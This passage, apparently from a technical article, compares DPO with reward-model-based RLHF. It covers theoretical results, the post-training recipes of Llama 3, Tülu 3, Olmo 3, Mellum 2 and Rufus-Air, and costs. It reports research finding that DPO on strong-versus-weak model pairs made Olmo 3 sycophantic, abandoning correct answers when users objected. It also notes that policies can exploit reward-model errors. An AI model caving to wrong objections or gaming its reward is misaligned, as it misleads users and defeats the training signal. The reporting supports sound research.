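The paper proves this for a task with two-token responses. The first token has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward directly. A reward model trained with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights needs on the order of $k \log d$ pairs, while DPO needs on the order of $d$. With 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, that is roughly 92 pairs against 10,000, ignoring constants. DPO can't benefit from the same penalty because its first-token weights also have to account for the second token, which can make all of them non-zero.

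The theorem shows that such a task exists, not that ordinary preference data resemble it. It also assumes that both methods are given the correct weights for the second token in advance. The paper includes a small test that trains an explicit reward and DPO's implicit reward on 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, labelled by which answer was better or safer. The explicit reward did better relative to the implicit one as the data became scarcer. This supports the earlier suggestion that implicit rewards fall further behind when trained on few examples.

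### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. Their equivalence theorem makes it even harder to explain why two-stage training often produces better policies, even though neither the reward model nor the fresh samples add information about people's preferences.

They first checked that the gap appears in a controlled comparison. Using Pythia models and the Reddit summaries, they trained an explicit reward model and an offline DPO policy from the same starting model on the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The offline and online policies used the same DPO loss, settings and number of training steps. GPT-4o preferred the online policy's summaries. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without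 any new human labels.

Several simpler explanations didn't account for the gap. Both runs used the same KL regularisation. Adding new prompts nearly tripled the online training data but barely changed the win rate, so the gap wasn't just due to a lack of examples. Online DPO still improved the offline policy when every response in the preference data came from the starting model, so the reward model was useful even without training on a wide variety of responses.

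Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples. Two-stage training first finds a fairly simple reward model that fits the preference pairs. The second stage then considers only policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if DPO could restrict its search in the same way, it would find the same policy, provided the models can represent the solutions. But nobody knows how to impose that restriction directly, so learning a reward model first is a practical substitute.

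This argument applies to large networks more readily than the misspecification argument, because it requires only that learning the best policy directly takes more preference pairs than learning a reward model first, not that the network is unable to represent that policy. The equivalence theorem still holds when both methods search the same set of functions. The methods differ when training favours simple reward models, because the corresponding policies may be complicated.

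Some of the evidence fits. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't need much capacity. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online DPO would lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words. With so few choices to make, writing should be about as easy as judging. Online DPO's advantage fell to about 1 percentage point.
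- They replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To judge a summary, a reward model would have to know the human-written text, and a policy that knew that text could simply repeat it. Online DPO brought no improvement.

These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but other explanations predict them too. The available pairs can cover two-word summaries much better than full ones, so fresh samples should matter less for the short ones. A reward model that has to predict the words of an unseen summary is probably inaccurate, and online training needs an accurate reward model.

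The effect of dataset size is also unclear. With enough pairs, DPO should learn the policy directly and close the gap, but the online policy's lead stayed at 10 to 12 points when the researchers trained on different fractions of the data. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. All these tests used summaries, so the size of the gap for a general-purpose assistant is unknown. Swamy and colleagues expect it to be larger on tasks that need long-range planning.

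### Good policies and accurate rankings

The main claim of Swamy and colleagues is about the quality of the policy's own responses, not how accurately a reward ranks given ones, so it is compatible with Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle test. In that test, judging routes was easy to learn but writing them wasn't, and the claim depends on this kind of gap. A second stage of reinforcement learning might not have fixed the policy, since it makes little progress unless the policy sometimes writes a correct route.

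The two papers disagree about why implicit rewards are often less accurate. In the summarisation experiments, explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences best, followed by an implicit reward without a reference policy, and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to write. An implicit reward behaves like a Q-function in reinforcement learning, which estimates after every token how well the response will turn out, and that is often harder to learn than a score for the finished text.

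The Hamiltonian-cycle result counts against this explanation, at least as a general rule. Razin and colleagues argue instead that implicit rewards depend more on particular tokens, which could account for the lower accuracy on summaries. Even if they are right, two-stage training could still produce better policies because a judge is easier to learn.

### A reference policy that prefers the wrong response

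In 2026, Yang and colleagues added a condition to the equivalence. This condition concerns the reference policy, not the size of the networks, and it fails when the reference policy favours the wrong response so strongly that the best policy also favours it.

Suppose the preferred response has a reward 1 point higher, $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.1 and the other response 0.9. Two-stage training multiplies the odds of the preferred response by $e$, which raises its probability only to 0.23, so the policy still usually produces the worse response.

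Yang and colleagues warn that DPO can get stuck in a region where the preferred response has gained probability relative to the other response but is still the less likely of the two. The best policy in this example lies in that region. With Bradley–Terry labels and a flexible policy, DPO also ends at 0.23, so the two methods give the same result even though the condition fails. They acknowledge that two-stage training also favours the worse response here, but describe this as the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, a description that also fits DPO's solution.

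They also argue that DPO's updates become too weak to escape this region. The weight on each pair starts at 0.5, regardless of which response the reference policy prefers. In the example, it would fall to 0.1 by the time the two responses were equally likely. If every label favoured the preferred response, the lower weight would slow training but not stop it.

The condition could fail quite often in large models. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, it fails if the reference policy makes the worse response more than about 22,000 times as likely as the better one. In long responses, a small difference per token is enough to produce that ratio. Developers who want the trained policy to make the preferred response more likely then need a better reference policy, a smaller $\beta$ or a different objective. Yang and colleagues propose changing the objective, which DPO and two-stage training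 share. Their constrained preference optimization (CPO) adds a requirement that the policy favour the preferred responses, and one version needs no reward model.

### Proposed repairs

AuxDPO, the repair Gopalan and colleagues propose, keeps the original goal and needs no reward model. It adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each labelled response, so the policy alone no longer has to fit every preference. The offsets can only take values that wouldn't change the policy two-stage training picks. In the two-prompt example, the offsets to the two reward gaps must therefore add up to zero. When the policy's log-odds are 1, which is the two-stage solution, offsets of +2 and −2 exactly reproduce the gaps of 3 and −1.

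Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, from 25.4% to 39.3%. DPO raised it to 27.1% and IPO to 31.7%. The comparison didn't include a model trained in two stages, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap between one-stage and two-stage training.

It is also unclear whether the offsets work as intended in a large network. Gopalan and colleagues note that there are usually far fewer labelled pairs than parameters. The restriction then has many more equations than offsets, and probably only offsets of zero satisfy them all, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. Their training procedure penalizes violations of the restriction instead of forbidding them, so the offsets can still have some effect, but the theory doesn't fully explain the gains.

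Reward distillation takes the opposite approach and brings back the explicit reward model. It trains the policy so that differences in its implicit rewards match differences in the reward model's scores, as in the Robust Preference Optimization paper of 2024. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* uses a loss of this kind on fresh samples as its form of reinforcement learning:

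$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big) - \big(\hat r_\theta(y_1) - \hat r_\theta(y_2)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

In the two-prompt example, the squared error is lowest when the policy's log-odds are 1, the average of 3 and −1. This differs from 0.45 because the policy is now trained on the size of each reward gap instead of the share of comparisons each response wins.

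## 2023 to 2026: what model developers do

In late 2023, many experts told Lambert that DPO had a fundamental limitation that conflicts with how RLHF works at scale. Developers have since published recipes for post-training (the stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant), and these recipes are a partial test of that claim. Meta used DPO for a 405-billion-parameter model, and DPO remained a common stage in open recipes through 2025. But Meta also trained a reward model, and two recipes from 2026 have no DPO stage.

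The table summarises six recipes. "Checkable" answers are ones that a program can verify, such as the solution to a maths problem.

| Model | DPO stage | Source of preference labels or rewards | Stage after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 (2023) | Yes | GPT-4's ratings | None |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Yes | Human annotators | Next round, six in all |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Yes | GPT-4o's ratings | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
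| Olmo 3 (2025) | Yes | Size of the model that wrote the response, or GPT-4.1's judgement | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | No | Programs that check answers | – |
| Rufus-Air (2026) | No | Programs and AI judges, then an open reward model | – |

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

Zephyr-β and Tülu 2, which made DPO popular in late 2023, were trained without an explicit reward model. They relied instead on a strong judge, GPT-4, which rated the responses in their preference data before training began.

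*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on Tülu 2, says that DPO scaled to 70 billion parameters without problems and avoided the engineering complexity of PPO. The developers knew of no larger DPO model that had been released. DPO improved AlpacaEval scores at every model size, but it also made answers longer, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers when used as a judge. The results showed that DPO works on large models, but not whether PPO would have done better.

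### Llama 3: a reward model and DPO

Llama 3 is the most informative case, because Meta trained an explicit reward model and still used DPO to update the policy. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta went through these steps in six rounds:

1. Annotators compared two responses to each prompt, written by different models, and sometimes edited the better one.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs of similar quality.
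3. The latest policy wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these picks and on other examples.
5. Meta then trained the resulting model with DPO, mainly on the most recent comparisons.

People, not the reward model, labelled the DPO pairs for Llama 3. The reward model still influenced the policy, because Meta fine-tuned on the response it scored highest out of 10 to 30, which trains a model to write responses that score highly. Llama 3 therefore combined DPO with a simple form of two-stage training. Meta used DPO and still trained a reward model separately from the policy, which Lambert had worried in 2023 would be impossible.

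Meta trained the reward model on both old and new comparisons, but for DPO it preferred the latest ones because their responses were closer to what the current policy wrote. This gave DPO some of the benefit of fresh samples, with new human labels instead of a reward model's scores. The comparisons were fairly broad: 82% were general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% other languages.

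Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit requirements. Meta already had a reward model, so the lack of one can't explain its choice of DPO. But Meta published no scores or settings for PPO, so readers can't tell how well those runs were tuned.

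Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. It left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a message, because they appear in both responses of a pair and the loss would push their probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspected that this made models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. It also added a supervised term with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop chosen responses from losing probability, the problem that Razin and colleagues studied. Meta used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, slightly above the rate that Lambert had called high in NVIDIA's 2023 comparison, so a suitable rate seems to depend heavily on the rest of the set-up.

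Lambert also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, from the same year, among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. These models rule out the strongest form of the objection, that DPO fails at scale, but developers may still need a reward model, since Meta used one in every round.

### Tülu 3 and checkable answers

The Tülu 3 developers built their preference pairs without a reward model. For each prompt, they collected responses from four models. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers used the response with the highest average as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from those with lower averages. The final datasets had about 271,000 pairs for the 8B model and 334,000 for the 70B model.

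For some prompts, one response came from Tülu 3's own supervised fine-tuned model. *Tulu 3* reports that including these responses improved DPO's results more than using only other models' responses. The choice of language model to judge the responses mattered less. When five models judged responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the resulting DPO models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

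The developers used DPO to test their data because it was simple and fast. They list 14 candidate mixtures, with average scores from 60.5 to 62.3. That range is wider than PPO's average lead over DPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. In the Tülu 3 comparison, PPO took 14 times as many node-hours as DPO, so one PPO run would use about as much compute as all 14 DPO runs. To test the labels as well as the prompts, PPO would also have needed a new reward model for each mixture. So a developer with a fixed budget may get a better model from DPO even if PPO is slightly better on any given dataset.

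The final DPO runs also used fairly little compute. Training took 10 hours on 8 H100 graphics processors for the 8B model and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70B model.

However, preference pairs aimed at maths and coding didn't improve those skills and slightly lowered the average score. Developers can train such skills more directly with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the last stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. In RLVR, the policy writes an answer, a program checks it, and the result of that check is the reward. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains that Tülu 3 gave the method its name and DeepSeek R1 made it popular in 2025. Xu and colleagues had already used PPO with similar rewards for programming in 2024.

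Like classic RLHF, RLVR uses reinforcement learning on fresh samples, but it has no learnt reward model, so its success isn't evidence that DPO is weaker for lacking one. RLVR can't replace preference training entirely, because no program can check whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. Lambert says that RLVR's main difficulty is generalising to other tasks. Tülu 3 used DPO to train on broad preferences and RLVR to train on answers that a program could check.

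### Strong answers paired with weak ones

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same three stages for its reasoning and instruction models: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. But many of its preference pairs came from a simpler method, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, writing every rejected one. According to Lambert, the developers of SmolLM3, another open model from 2025, independently chose the same pairing.

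The developers assume that the larger model's response is better, so no person, reward model or AI judge has to compare the two. This method is based on *delta learning*, the hypothesis that the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. The method departs from the Tülu 3 developers' advice to include the policy's own responses.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out which reward explains such labels best. If model $C$ writes all the chosen responses and model $R$ all the rejected ones, it is

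$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the response.

Suppose the strong model shows its working in 60% of answers and the weak model in 30%. In 42% of pairs only the chosen response shows working (0.6 × 0.7), and in 12% only the rejected one does (0.4 × 0.3), so the odds in favour of showing working are 3.5 to 1. If a third model starts out showing its working half the time, DPO with $\beta = 1$ would raise this to 78%. The policy can exceed the strong model's 60% because it learns from the difference between the two models.

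The same can happen with habits that nobody meant to teach. Blank and colleagues asked Olmo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer, then had the user object to the correct answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. RLVR left that rate about the same.

The Qwen pairs caused most of the increase. Qwen3-32B gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on pairs from different teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates, which fits the formula well.

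Olmo 3's DPO data also included 125,000 pairs selected with GPT-4.1 from the responses of 23 models. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half the effect of the full dataset. The official Tülu 3 8B model was trained on pairs of responses from many models, rated by GPT-4o, and it gave in slightly less often after DPO than before. When Blank and colleagues rewrote Tülu 3's preference data with the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

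### Auditing the data or the reward

This problem is hard to find by reading the pairs. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 involved a factual correction by the user, and none of those 11 showed a model wrongly giving in. Blank and colleagues also removed up to 60,000 pairs with a filtering method that works for other unwanted behaviours, but this had little effect.

With a separate reward model, developers could also write a few hundred conversations in which a user wrongly objects, and check whether the model scores replies that keep the correct answer higher than replies that give way. If it didn't, they could penalise giving way or retrain the reward model before using it to train any policy.

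A reward model would not have prevented the problem, because both methods favour the same reward when trained on the same pairs. Blank and colleagues cite work by Shapira and others showing that a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general if the preference data favour it. Developers who use DPO can run the same test on the finished policy, and DPO takes little enough compute that they can repeat it with different data.

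### Is there still a DPO stage in 2026?

Two other recipes from late 2025 kept a stage of this kind, according to Lambert. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with length-normalised DPO on partly fresh data before a final pass of RLVR. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with a related loss in one offline stage. A generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its judgement, scored the data, but NVIDIA did not optimise the policy directly against it. In October 2026, *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, still listed supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical post-training methods.

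Mellum 2, from May 2026, goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to RLVR. Its developers explain in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) that they didn't need a reward model because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data. They also feared that a reward model's errors could obscure the useful signal. The recipe uses neither DPO nor a reward model, so it doesn't favour either side of the dispute.

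The training described in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what DPO's critics had in mind. A team at Amazon started with the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the model went through six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. A last stage used GRPO to improve open-ended answers, with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters.

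The team chose this method over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses rather than to a fixed dataset. They took about 76,000 prompts from the Helpful and Harmless data and ignored the human labels that DPO would have used. On Arena-Hard v2, the last stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. They report no comparison with DPO for this stage, so it isn't clear how much of the gain DPO could have achieved.

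The reward model also turned out to be unreliable on many kinds of prompt:

- With unfiltered Helpful and Harmless prompts, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse.
- With the more varied and complex prompts of HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined.
- On prompts with complicated instructions or tool use, the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met the requirements.

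Chang and colleagues therefore used the reward model only for open-ended answers, and only at the end, so that the policy had less time to exploit its errors. A reward model can score any prompt, which is the main reason to expect reward-model training to have an advantage over DPO in general use. In Rufus-Air, however, other rewards, such as code tests, covered most of the range of tasks. Ivison and colleagues' earlier experiments with extra prompts had also suggested that the ability to score any prompt matters less than expected.

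### Cost and reuse

DPO needs fewer resources, which matters most to a team without a reinforcement learning system. A team that already runs RLVR can generate responses at scale, so it only has to add a reward model to train on preferences as well. Chang and colleagues used a reward model that others had published.

Their largest known use of compute was supervised fine-tuning, which took about 832 node-days. Replacing the last stage with DPO would probably have saved only a small part of the total. Lambert expects the growth of reasoning models to bring investment back to reinforcement learning for preferences too, and to make its lead over DPO permanent.

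Developers can also use one reward model for several tasks, so the effort of training it serves more than one purpose. Meta used its reward model to pick responses for fine-tuning and to help filter training data. Developers can also keep using a reward model for best-of-$n$ sampling after training, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) points out. Judging responses with a reward model takes little compute, since it outputs a single number instead of a written assessment. In 2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that reward models also ranked responses much better in his team's tests than general language models prompted to pick the better response.

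Developers can also combine a reward model's score with other signals. For example, Chang and colleagues lowered the score of responses that were too long. DPO users can get a similar effect by changing the preference pairs or the loss, as the Tülu 3 developers did with length normalisation, but they have to train the policy again to see the result.

These benefits depend on how reliable the reward model is. When Meta rated the quality of training examples, the ratings from its reward model and from Llama 3 often differed, so Meta kept examples that got a high rating from either one. For tool use, picking responses with the reward model brought no gain, and Meta left that step out.

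### Lambert's later assessment

Lambert, who helped build the Tülu and Olmo models, has taken a more definite view since 2023. In his textbook, he concludes from the controlled comparisons that DPO and its relatives are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. He still advises most practitioners to start with these methods, because they are simple and perform well, and because the data often matter far more than the algorithm.

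In his March 2026 talk, Lambert said DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance. He didn't say how he measured this, but Ivison and colleagues' results give a similar figure if he meant the share of the improvement. According to Interconnects, DPO on UltraFeedback gained 4.2 points over the starting model and PPO gained another 1.2, so DPO achieved 78% of the total gain.

In his lecture course, Lambert describes DPO as a way to get to a good model "but not to the best model". He suggests that DPO works well in recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner recipes. He thinks most laboratories have the engineers to use methods with higher peak performance. He presents these views as hypotheses, and outsiders can't easily check the one about laboratories.

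Closed laboratories disclose little about their post-training. In 2024, people in the industry told Lambert off the record that PPO can outperform DPO by "well more than 5% on average", but Interconnects notes that such claims do not specify the tests. Chang and colleagues complain that even developers who release their models' weights tend to leave out details another team would need.

The wide adoption of DPO shows that it is useful, but not that it is as good as two-stage training. Developers may accept a slightly weaker method because it lets them test more data, or because a later stage of reinforcement learning will provide much of the improvement. Likewise, a recipe without DPO doesn't show that DPO would have made the model worse. Meta and the Tülu 3 developers tried both DPO and PPO on their own models and chose DPO, but only the Tülu 3 developers published scores.
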